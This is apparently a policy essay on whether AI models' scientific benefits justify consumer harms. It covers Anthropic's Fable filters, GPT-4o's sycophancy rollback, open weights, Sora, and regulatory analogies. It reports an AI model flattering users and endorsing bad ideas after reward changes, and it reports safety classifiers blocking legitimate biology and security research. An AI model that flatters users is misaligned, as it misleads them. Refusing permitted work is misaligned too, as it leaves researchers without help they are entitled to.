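When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The filters made little difference to most customers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on an independent index of AI performance, even with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged requests.

But the 5% includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, and it averages over everyone. If one session in 30 involved biology (an invented figure) and the filter caught all of them, the average would be about 3%, but a biologist would trigger the filter every time. Anthropic admits that it launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, even though it had promoted the model as a tool for discovering drugs. Researchers objected at once, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

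The August update reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining rerouted requests were legitimate. The change mainly helped people who wanted to understand a lab result or study for an exam. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research". In the same month, the company offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists could use only its Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

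With Fable 5.1, programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to permit searches for vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show that the classifier had become 60% more accurate. Anthropic acknowledged in its technical documentation that the new filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

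In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how many additional refusals an earlier Anthropic filter, aimed mainly at chemical weapons, caused in a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A narrow filter can evidently cause very few extra refusals for the general public. It would be more useful here to know what share of working biologists' legitimate requests the current filters block, but Anthropic's announcements give only averages and relative improvements.

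The filters seem to lower the model's scores very little across a mixture of scientific tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that models carry out on a computer, the model scored 75.3% without its filters (as Mythos 5.2) and 74.6% with them (as Fable 5.2). Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap was larger on a coding test in September, when Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

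A vetted biologist who only designs proteins may lose only a little by having access to Claude Opus 5.5 but not Mythos 5.2. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos scored 85.1%, and Opus scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. An unvetted biologist gets Opus with its safeguards on, and Anthropic publishes no score for that version.

Most of the burden falls on a fairly small group of people who do sensitive work in biology or cybersecurity but lack the right credentials. Safeguards against weapons and hacking cause almost all of it. These figures give no evidence that biologists lose anything when a company makes its chatbot less flattering or less willing to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers.

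### What a developer cannot fix one product at a time

Filters work best when the harm comes from a recognisable kind of request. They are less suited to flattery, which can appear in an answer to almost anything. OpenAI learned in April 2025 that flattery is hard to contain once it is in a model's parameters.

On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised terrible ideas and endorsed almost anything they said. According to OpenAI, several training changes, including one that rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from the usual tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the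 update anyway.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which reduced the symptoms but did not eliminate the problem. To do that, it had to replace the model's parameters for everybody, so the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had served both a student who wanted honest criticism of a thesis and someone who wanted comfort after a breakup.

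The model's benefits didn't depend on its flattery. OpenAI couldn't easily remove the flattery for lonely users alone, but it could remove it for all users, and researchers had no reason to miss it. If anything, a model that points out the flaw in an experiment is more useful to a scientist than one that flatters.

OpenAI could recover so quickly because the fault was new and it still had the older version. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because of the personal data used to train it. That fault, however, went back to the original model. OpenAI added disclosures and offered to erase information that people considered inaccurate, but told the authority that correcting the inaccuracies was technically impossible at the time.

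A trained model has no separate record of each person that a company could delete, as a database does. What the model has learned about someone is spread across parameters that also serve other purposes. The company can filter a name out of the answers, which may be all the person wants, but this doesn't change the parameters. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the data, at great expense, and then replace it in every product that uses it. Sun and colleagues see a possible regulatory gap in an order that covers only the service. They compare the Italian case with that of Clearview AI, which trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Clearview argued that its algorithm was separate from its database, but regulators in several places still rejected the system.

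In the case of the companion app AlienChat, Sun and colleagues read the judgment as placing the fault with the system rather than the underlying model. Retraining the model would have been a clumsy remedy for such a harm, because it would have affected every other app built on the model, and a different system prompt might have been enough. The model's maker could normally also train the model to resist harmful system prompts, or stop serving a customer who wrote them, as long as it kept control of the model.

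### When anyone can download the model

Some developers give up that control on purpose by publishing the model's parameters, also called weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Most of the safeguards in this section, including classifiers, routing, age estimates and identity checks, run on the developer's servers and are not part of the download. A person who runs the model elsewhere decides whether to use any of them. The only safeguards that come with the copy are the habits the model learned in training, and that person can train it further to change those habits.

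*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI at the point of use. Commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them in production, but this readiness assumes a cooperative deployer and users of low or medium skill. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but controls that a platform runs around the model can survive. A cloud company that hosts an open model can therefore still check its customers and filter their requests. These safeguards don't apply to someone who runs the model on a private machine, which becomes easier as developers fit more capable models onto consumer hardware.

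Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because it controlled every copy. If it had published the weights, it could have released a better version and asked people to switch, but the old one would have stayed in circulation. Similarly, a supplier could not recall a published model that contains somebody's personal data, or cut off a companion app like AlienChat that runs on one.

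Open weights appeal to scientists largely because they avoid the problems behind the complaints about Fable. A toxicologist doesn't have to apply for access or worry that a classifier will misread a question. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and nobody will alter the model halfway through a study. Open models can also be good enough to be useful. GLM 5.3 came last among the five agents in the physics test described earlier, but it still solved 21 of the 50 problems.

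The developer of an open model has to do most of the work of separating dangerous capabilities from harmless ones before publication, and there is some evidence that this can work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of further training on the subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. But this safeguard applies to every user, so a vaccine researcher who downloads the model gets one with the same gaps in its knowledge as everyone else.

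## Whether benefits to science can justify harms to consumers

People defend AI models by adding up a model's benefits and harms across all its uses and arguing that the benefits are larger. This is called the bundled justification, though different people mean different things by it. A developer will struggle to excuse harm to a lonely teenager by citing the model's benefits to chemists if it could protect the teenager without making the model less useful for chemistry.

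Some people who say that benefits to science justify harms to consumers mean that the world is better off with the model on balance. It helps people find proofs and perhaps medicines, though it may also leave some users more dependent or more convinced of bad ideas. Others argue that research on large models is extremely expensive and consumers help to pay for it, so a government that closed the chatbot could also lose the medical research. Still others think that nobody can separate the uses, because the abilities that make a model a good research assistant also make it persuasive or dangerous elsewhere.

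The claim about total benefits and harms is the hardest to check because much of it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. According to The New World's *Rats in a sack*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the promise that AI will cure cancer is now "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people find it deceptive. Amodei was discussing public trust and may well still expect the cure. But anyone who counts future cures should discount them for the chance that they are never found, while some of the harms may already have happened.

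### Two tests and an example

Write Bᵢ for the benefit of a model's use number i, and Hᵢ for its harm. A model with n uses passes the bundled test if the sum of its benefits exceeds the sum of its harms:

B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ > H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ

It passes the use-by-use test only if each use does more good than harm:

Bᵢ > Hᵢ for every use i

If the uses don't affect one another, a model whose uses each pass on their own will also pass when they are judged together. But a model can pass as a whole even if some of its uses would fail on their own, because one very beneficial use can outweigh several harmful ones.

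Suppose, in invented units, that a model's scientific uses produce 100 of benefit, and that its consumer use produces 40 of benefit and 60 of harm. A safeguard that costs 10 would cut the harm to 15. Closing the consumer service would remove its benefit and its harm, but science would also lose 30 in funding.

| Option | Science | Consumer benefit | Consumer harm | Cost of safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
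| As things stand | 100 | 40 | −60 | 0 | 80 |
| With the safeguard | 100 | 40 | −15 | −10 | 115 |
| Consumer service closed | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The model passes the bundled test with 140 of benefit against 60 of harm. The harm could more than double and the model would still pass. If researchers used it to make another discovery worth 50, the company could let its chatbot cause another 50 of harm and pass by the same margin. It is hard to believe that discoveries in chemistry should permit a companion app to cause more harm.

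The bundled test is easy to pass because it compares the model with having no model at all. Someone who cares only about totals has no reason to settle for a positive total when a higher one is available. By that standard, the company should adopt the safeguard, which raises the total from 80 to 115.

The consumer service fails the use-by-use test as it stands, because its benefit of 40 is less than its harm of 60. With the safeguard, it passes by 15. If no safeguard were available, a regulator who applied the test strictly would close the service, and the total would fall from 80 to 70. This is because the test ignores the 30 that consumers contribute to science. If that counted as a benefit of the consumer service, the service would pass by 10.

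So the need for funding is a good reason not to close the service, but it is no reason to leave out the safeguard.

### How much revenue a safeguard could cost

A company might object that the safeguard would drive customers away and so reduce funding for science. In this example, that lost funding alone could not make the safeguard a mistake. If the loss to science is L, the total with the safeguard is 115 − L, which is better than 80 as long as L is less than 35. Even closing the whole consumer service would reduce the benefit to science by only 30.

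Customers who leave also give up whatever they were getting from the product, though, and a fair calculation should include that. Suppose a fraction f of the consumer business disappears, and that the consumers' benefit, the remaining harm and the funding for science all shrink in proportion, while the safeguard still costs 10:

total = 100 − 30f + (1 − f)(40 − 15) − 10 = 115 − 55f

This falls to 80 when f is about 0.64, so the company would have to lose almost two-thirds of its consumer business before the safeguard did more harm than good. If everyone who left moved to a rival as harmful as the original product, the break-even point would fall to about 47%.

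These results depend on how well the safeguard works. If it cut the harm only from 60 to 45, the total would be 85 before any loss of business, and losing 20% of the business would cancel the improvement (ignoring any move to rivals). A company with a weak safeguard and customers who are likely to leave might have a decent argument against the safeguard. It would need evidence that the safeguard is weak and that customers would leave, and the claim that its consumers pay for science is not evidence for either.

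The limit of 35 also applies if the safeguard makes the model itself worse at science. People who call the uses inseparable are in effect predicting a loss of that size, which is more than a third of the scientific benefit in this example. Nobody has shown that a safeguard against flattery causes a loss anywhere near that large. Even Fable's filters for biology and hacking barely lowered its score on a broad set of research tasks.

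### Sora

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the argument from funding to defend Sora, a video app the company had released on 30 September. People could use it to generate short videos, put themselves and their friends in them, and scroll through a feed of other people's videos. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer* reports that Altman had recently linked 10 gigawatts of computing power to a possible cure for cancer. A critic on X contrasted that ambition with the new app, which the critic described as "AI slop videos marketed as personalized ads".

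Altman replied, "we do mostly need the capital for build AI that can do science" (Griffin, 2025, quotes the post at length in *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*). He said almost all of OpenAI's research effort was going into artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. He added that it was also nice to make people smile with new products and, "hopefully", make some money, given how much computing the company needed. Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* interpreted the post as acknowledging a financial motive.

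One objection from researchers was that the Sora app was a distraction. In a comment reproduced in the blog post *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks, asked why a company that expected general intelligence within a few years would spend staff time on the app. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, thought that Altman was now betting the company on selling advertisements next to junk.

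The other objection was that the app was bad for people, regardless of what it funded. Ed Newton-Rex, a critic of AI companies' use of copyrighted work, called it a "short video app designed for addiction". The political scientist Jose Marichal worried that fake videos would come to dominate what people see online, because citizens need mostly reliable information to govern themselves. O'Brien (2025) reports his view in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, along with OpenAI's promise to poll users regularly about their wellbeing. Some of OpenAI's researchers were also uneasy. Boaz Barak felt a "mix of worry and excitement", and John Hallman admitted to "some concern" but praised the team's work on the design, according to *I’ve fallen into Sora’s slippery slop*.

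Altman's point about capital addresses only the criticism that Sora is a distraction. Using the profits from an addictive product to fund a laboratory does not make the product less addictive.

Altman seems to have seen this, because the launch announcement set a separate standard for the app. Most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service (The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app if users' lives don't improve*). This is close to a use-by-use test, and it doesn't count benefits to science in Sora's favor. The test is lenient, since an app could pass while harming 49% of its users, and people don't always judge well how a habit has affected them. The researcher Ryan Lowe thought the principles deserved praise if OpenAI followed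 through, but pointed out that market forces stop most social media companies from keeping such promises.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, six days before the app had been out for six months. The app used a great deal of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). It was also unprofitable and created legal risk, as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* explains. Neither article mentions the six-month standard as a reason.

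Altman had defended Sora as a way to help fund science, but the app was unprofitable, and while it ran it took computing power that researchers or other customers could have used. Altman had only hoped that Sora would make money, however, and also had a second argument. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast interview by the investment firm a16z, Altman predicted that building good video models would help OpenAI's research, because a model that can simulate the world may matter more to general intelligence than people think. That might be true, but OpenAI could have built a video model without attaching a social network.

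The closure didn't shift Sora's resources to scientists either. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, had told staff the week before that the company would concentrate on coding and business users. In April the head of its science initiative and the head of Sora announced on the same day that they were leaving (Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026)). OpenAI has kept working on science since then, but anyone who counts closing a consumer product as a gain for research should check where the money and computing power went.

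### How much research consumers pay for

ChatGPT is a better test of the argument than Sora, which was a small part of OpenAI. In October 2024 consumers brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI CFO says 75 per cent of its revenue comes from paying consumers*. By the start of 2026 they brought in 60%. Business customers overtook them that summer, months earlier than the company had forecast, finance chief Sarah Friar told shareholders (The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*). In the third quarter each group accounted for about half of OpenAI's $10 billion in revenue, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

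OpenAI's operating loss in the same quarter was $10.9 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company is still far from profitable. Revenue and loss together imply spending of about $21 billion, so the $5 billion from consumers would cover a little under a quarter of it. Even that share overstates what consumers contribute to research, because OpenAI first has to pay for the computing that answers their questions and those of hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. The published figures don't show how much, if anything, is left for research.

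Investors cover much of the gap. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). ChatGPT's enormous audience presumably attracts some of those investors, who might invest less if OpenAI closed ChatGPT. Consumers can also help without paying. Altman told a16z that ChatGPT had been very useful in building better models. So closing ChatGPT could plausibly cause a large loss to science, though nobody outside the company can quantify it.

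Anthropic is a useful comparison because it has far fewer consumers than OpenAI. Businesses provide about 80% of its revenue, according to the investment data firm PitchBook (2026). MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* includes a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the attack on HAWK both came from Anthropic's models. The company is also profitable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses the company's filing for its public share sale to calculate a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

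A company can evidently do some of the best AI-assisted science without a mass-market chatbot, but this doesn't quite show that consumers are unnecessary. Some of Anthropic's business customers build their own consumer products on its models, and investors had given Anthropic $141 billion, which few other companies could raise.

Some people think that consumer products have held science back. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that, given the choice, the company would have delayed releasing its AI to the public and worked on more scientific projects like AlphaFold. The blogger Philipp Dubach builds on this remark in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, estimating that the computing to train AlphaFold 2 cost under $1 million (the price per chip that Dubach quotes gives slightly more), a tiny amount compared with what companies spend on running chatbots. In Dubach's view, the commercial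 race drew talented people into tuning chatbots and filled data centres with equipment for running them. Dubach argues that science lost the institution's attention, not its funding, which Google's search profits already provided.

Dubach is probably right about AlphaFold, although the training cost excludes salaries and failed experiments. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models. Dubach wrote that experience with millions of chatbot users reveals nothing about whether a model can do hard science. But the general-purpose models developed alongside those chatbots now solve physics research problems for a couple of dollars each, and they cost far more than $1 million to train. Training them requires funding, and Dubach's preferred source, search advertising, is also a consumer business with its own critics.

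Inside a company, a chatbot and a research programme also compete for the same staff and chips. Altman told a16z that when chips are scarce, OpenAI almost always gives them to research first, apart from short periods when a new feature becomes very popular. In *OpenAI is prioritizing ChatGPT over long-term research*, Cristina Criddle reported for the Financial Times that, according to her sources, the company was moving resources from long-term research to its chatbot and senior staff had left as a result. Both accounts could be true if much of the research that gets priority goes into improving the next ChatGPT. In that case, consumer revenue pays for science only insofar as the next ChatGPT is also good at science, as new versions often have been so far.

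### Who bears the harm

If we judge by total harm, 60 units count the same whoever suffers them. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation in order to live longer, because the pain and the extra years belong to the same life. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if one person's gain could make up for another's loss in the same way. Philosophers usually call this objection the separateness of persons.

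In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, while many people watch a World Cup match. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should, however many people are watching, because no viewer has nearly as much at stake as the trapped man.

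Scanlon's reasoning counts against some scientific benefits much more than others. An earlier proof of a theorem that most mathematicians already believed, or a calculation that saves a physicist a day, seems too small a benefit to justify a suicide, much like the football match in Scanlon's example. A cure for a fatal disease is different, because each patient it saves has as much at stake as the person harmed. Most of the well-documented results from general-purpose models so far are of the lesser kind, in mathematics, cryptography and theoretical physics, so developers who cite cures are mostly referring to future benefits.

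A defender could answer that chatbot users and future patients are largely the same people. Suppose, using invented figures, every user has a one in 100,000 risk of serious harm and a one in 1,000 chance of someday needing a medicine that would not exist without the model. Nearly everyone would accept that gamble in advance, including those who are later harmed. This is a good argument as long as the risk is similar for everyone, but it becomes much weaker once a company can tell that some users, such as teenagers or people in crisis, face far higher risks. Everyone who accepts the gamble would also prefer to take it with a safeguard.

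### Consent and compensation

Nobody forces people to use a chatbot, and adults can reasonably take risks for their own comfort or amusement. Altman appealed to this idea with Sora, saying that if people truly wanted to scroll and be angry, OpenAI would help them do so. But someone who signs up for company in the evenings has agreed, at most, to accept the product's risks in return for what it offers, not to be made worse off so that a laboratory can have more chips. A person who joins a medical trial does volunteer for something like this, after researchers have explained the risks, and can withdraw at any time.

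Consent is also weakest among the people who most need protection. A fifteen-year-old can't fully consent. Users may not realize that a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them is flattering them, and those who become dependent on it find it harder to leave. A company can make leaving harder still. Shortly after Sora's launch, one user found that deleting a Sora account would also delete the user's ChatGPT account and bar them from signing up again.

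A product may also harm people who have never used it, and its users' consent does not justify that harm. OpenAI generally asked public figures for permission before Sora could show them, but it expected film studios and artists to object if they didn't want their characters to appear.

If consent is missing, compensation might justify the harm instead. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In the example, science gains only 30 of its 100 from the consumer service, since it would still have 70 if the service closed. That is half of what it would need to compensate for the 60 of harm. The consumers who benefit would have to contribute as well, and after full compensation the two groups would share a surplus of 10. With the safeguard in place, the harm is 15 and science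 could cover it alone.

In practice, nobody is making these payments. Families who believe that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's self-harm have had to sue, and it is hard to show what would have happened without it. Money also compensates poorly for a death. However, a company that had to pay for the harm would have a strong reason to adopt the safeguard, because spending 10 would save it 45.

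### Whether the harm is necessary

The objections from separate persons, consent and compensation all have respectable replies, and people who are comfortable with adding up benefits and harms may reject all three. They would find it harder to reject the requirement that a harm be necessary to the benefit. A hospital that cures thousands of patients a year can't use those cures to excuse surgeons who don't wash their hands, because the cures don't depend on unwashed hands.

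To meet this requirement, a developer has to justify the particular feature that causes the harm. Showing that ChatGPT helps to fund research is not enough if a less flattering ChatGPT would fund nearly as much. Altman has more or less conceded that a less flattering version is technically feasible. When a16z asked him how difficult it was to fix ChatGPT's excessive agreeableness, he said it was "not at all hard to deal with".

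Altman then added that many users want the flattery, and that some were asking for it back. This is the most serious form of the funding argument, because the feature that harms people may also be the one that keeps them paying. A company could test this fairly easily by giving a randomly chosen group of subscribers a less flattering version for six months and counting how many cancelled. Altman expected users to choose between personalities for the time being, which might limit the loss of customers but would also let the people most at risk choose the most flattering one.

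If the experiment showed a large loss, the developer would have a stronger case when total benefits and harms are compared, but a weaker one in other respects, because its income would depend on the harm. That is harder to justify than a useful product harming a few people as an unwanted side effect. A business that funded its research through users' inability to stop talking to its chatbot would be using those people to pay for other people's medicines, and most of us would want a very good reason before accepting that, if we accepted it at all.

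Some harms may still be necessary, at least for now. A new product has faults that nobody can find until people use it, and even a good safeguard misses cases. The remaining 15 in the example is this kind of harm. Weighing such harm against the benefits is reasonable as long as the company keeps looking for ways to reduce it.

### The case for weighing uses together

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht offers the best reply for those who want to weigh all the uses at once. Leicht objects that regulators who treat AI as a product decide whether each kind of harm is acceptable on its own, with no way to account for benefits elsewhere. Liability works the same way, since a company can't escape one person's claim by showing how many others it has helped.

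This matters more because, in Leicht's view, developers often can't remove the harm on its own. The general knowledge and skill at explaining things that make a model an excellent tutor for children can also help a dangerous criminal, so a rule that weakened the model for the criminal would also weaken it for the child. Somebody then has to decide how much teaching to give up for how much safety, and a regulator responsible only for crime is badly placed to do it.

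Leicht also expects politics to make the problem worse. In every field that AI reaches, some people will notice its harms. Opponents of scams will ask for rules against scams, and unions for rules to protect jobs. Each demand is reasonable and easy to support. But the benefits of a general-purpose model are spread across everyone, including people who don't yet know they will fall ill, so hardly anybody lobbies for them. Leicht foresees a patchwork of restrictions that does far more harm than its supporters realised, followed by a backlash that removes the useful rules along with the rest. He would rather have governments regulate the companies that build AI, and the data and computing power that go into it.

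Some evidence already supports the first part of this account. Fable 5's first biology filter was so broad that it hindered students and doctors until Anthropic retrained it. Anthropic could correct its mistake within a few months, but a legislature might need years to correct the same one.

Leicht is much less persuasive about harms to consumers. He is willing to accept "some preventable near-future harms" in return for better policy overall, and he says he has seen no way of preventing them that wouldn't also prevent the technological change. But OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model within days without giving up any science, and its settings for teenagers barely affect chemists. The abilities that can't be separated in Leicht's example are knowledge and skill at explaining. A research assistant doesn't need to be able to flatter users or engage in sexual role play with minors.

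It is also debatable whether a court should consider the good a company has done when someone sues it. For the person harmed, the whole value of liability is that their claim doesn't shrink when the company helps somebody else. Leicht replies, drawing on the policy writer Dean Ball, that a company can't always foresee what its AI will do. If it has to pay for every harm, however careful it was, and gets no credit for the good it does, it may decide not to offer the product at all. That is a fair objection to strict liability, under which reasonable care is no defence. It is much weaker if the company pays only when it left out a safeguard that a careful developer would have used.

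Some product rules do take benefits into account. Regulators of medicines, for instance, weigh a drug's benefits against its side effects for the patients who will take it. A regulator could do the same for a companion chatbot, weighing the comfort it gives isolated people against the dependence it creates. This would meet part of Leicht's complaint without counting the underlying model's scientific benefits, such as a proof in number theory, in the chatbot's favour.

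Leicht's most useful point for regulators is that assessing products one at a time can miss harms they cause together. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, he argues, an assessment of any one phone or app would have missed it, because the damage came from their combined spread. Similarly, each AI companion might pass a use-by-use test with a small benefit to its users, while together they could leave a generation with fewer friends. To catch that, somebody has to add up effects across many products and companies. But this means combining the effects of similar products on the same teenagers, which doesn't require offsetting the harms with the models' benefits to science.

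## How the law treats chemicals, drugs and other products with many uses

Long before AI, governments had to deal with things that help in one use and harm in another. A solvent that is useful in a laboratory can kill someone who uses it in a bathroom, and the X-rays that find a tumour can also be used needlessly to check the fit of a shoe. A company can rarely excuse the harm from one use by citing the benefits of another. The main exception is for prescription drugs, and it depends on having a doctor between the company and the patient.

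### Chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act has caused a long argument about whether to judge a chemical as a whole or one use at a time. Since 2016 the act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to evaluate existing chemicals under their "conditions of use", meaning the known, intended or foreseeable ways people make, use and dispose of them. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk, it must write rules to remove that risk.

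Dichloromethane is a solvent that strips paint very well. Its vapour killed at least 85 people in the United States between 1980 and 2018, several while refinishing bathtubs in small bathrooms. Laboratories also use it, and manufacturers need it to make a refrigerant. In 2020 the EPA judged 53 conditions of use separately and found an unreasonable risk in 47. Two years later it replaced those findings with a single finding that dichloromethane as a whole presents an unreasonable risk, and said that 52 of the 53 uses contributed to it.

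A 2024 rule made the single finding the standard for all chemicals. According to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, the EPA must also identify the uses that "significantly contribute" to the risk, and can't leave any use out of an evaluation. Considering all uses together helps when one person is exposed to the same chemical in several ways. Someone might breathe a little of a solvent at work and a little more while restoring a chair at home, and each exposure could look acceptable on its own. Leicht raises a similar concern about judging phones and apps separately.

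In 2025 the EPA proposed going back to a separate risk finding for each use of a chemical, as in its 2017 rule. According to *EPA's Proposed Course Corrections to TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures*, the agency's main objection to a single finding for the whole chemical is that one unreasonable risk sends every use to the rule-writing stage, even uses the agency had found safe enough. Industry critics add that a finding of no unreasonable risk is supposed to override state restrictions, and that companies will hardly ever get one if a single risky use rules it out for the whole chemical.

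The EPA planned to issue the final version of its new rule in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, while a federal appeals court was considering related cases. In about May, a National Law Review article still described the 2024 rule as current, with a replacement expected later in the year. The choice of rule matters in practice because a court has ordered the agency to finish ten evaluations by 31 December 2026 (Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*).

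Judging a whole chemical differs from the bundled justification because it adds up only the risks. The EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) requires the agency to judge risk "without consideration of costs or non-risk factors", so dichloromethane's value to chemists can't offset the deaths in bathrooms. The EPA considers benefits later, when it decides what to do about the risk, and can then exempt a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative. In 2024 it banned dichloromethane for consumers and for most industrial purposes, but let laboratories and some manufacturers keep using it under strict exposure limits.

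A regulator could treat a general-purpose model in the same way. It could examine the whole model, find that it presents an unreasonable risk because of harm to teenagers, and then restrict companion apps while leaving laboratory tools alone.

The EPA's critics and defenders also disagree about safeguards. The 2024 rule bars the agency from assuming that workers wear protective equipment, while the 2025 proposal would let it take that equipment into account. Someone evaluating a chatbot must likewise decide whether to assume that its filters work. That assumption is fairly reasonable if the developer runs the filters itself and tests them, but poor if anybody can download the model without them.

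But dichloromethane is the same molecule in every can, while an AI model can behave quite differently with another system prompt. Toxicologists can measure how much dichloromethane a person has inhaled, but there is no comparable measure of exposure to conversation with a model. The EPA could also list all 53 of the chemical's conditions of use, which would be harder to do for a general-purpose model.

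### Drugs

Drug regulators approve a medicine for a particular condition in a particular group of patients, called an indication, and weigh its benefits and risks for that group. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of Avastin for breast cancer because later trials had not shown that it helped those patients live longer or better. The drug kept its approvals for cancers of the bowel, lung, kidney and brain. If the FDA had assessed all the uses together, the good results in bowel cancer might have led it to keep the breast cancer approval.

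Thalidomide is the more famous example. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Roughly 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, before companies took it off most markets in 1961 and 1962. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave the drug to a leprosy patient who couldn't sleep, and found that it relieved a very painful complication of the disease.

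The FDA approved thalidomide for that complication in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2006, under unusually strict controls. Doctors, pharmacists and patients all had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception, and pharmacists could hand out only 28 days' supply at a time. The molecule was the same as in 1957, but the rules on who could get it had changed. Those rules mattered, because in Brazil, where many leprosy patients took thalidomide under looser controls, more babies were born with the same malformations.

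Relief for leprosy patients was a good reason to let them have thalidomide, but not to give it to pregnant women. Critics of the bundled justification want a similar approach to AI, in which the benefits of one use don't justify another.

Approval by indication still leaves American doctors free to prescribe a drug for other conditions. Before 2006, most thalidomide in the US went to cancer patients this way. The manufacturer, Celgene, was not allowed to promote unapproved uses, and in 2017 it paid $280 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it had done so for thalidomide and a related drug. So the FDA controls which uses the company may promote, and leaves decisions about other uses to a doctor who knows the patient.

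Testing a product for a specific use, as drug regulators do, would be hard to copy for a chatbot with no particular purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that evaluators of a task-specific system know what it is supposed to do, can cover the range of inputs it will meet and can repeat each other's tests. Evaluators of a general-purpose system have none of these advantages. No trial could show whether ChatGPT "works" in the way that one can show whether thalidomide heals skin lesions in leprosy patients. Developers also update their models every few months, and a drug that changed that often would need new trials each time.

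Approval for a specific use might work for narrower products. Therabot, the mental health chatbot, serves a defined group of patients whose symptoms can be measured, so a regulator could approve it for depression without deciding anything about the underlying model.

### Radiation

Radiation rules come closest to the use-by-use test. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries build on, holds that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. National regulators apply this principle to each type of practice, normally before it begins.

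From the 1920s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that let children see their toes inside new shoes. The machines exposed children and shop assistants to radiation, although a parent could check the fit with a thumb. Pennsylvania banned them in 1957 and other states followed, without needing to decide whether X-rays were good for humanity overall. Hospitals went on using X-rays.

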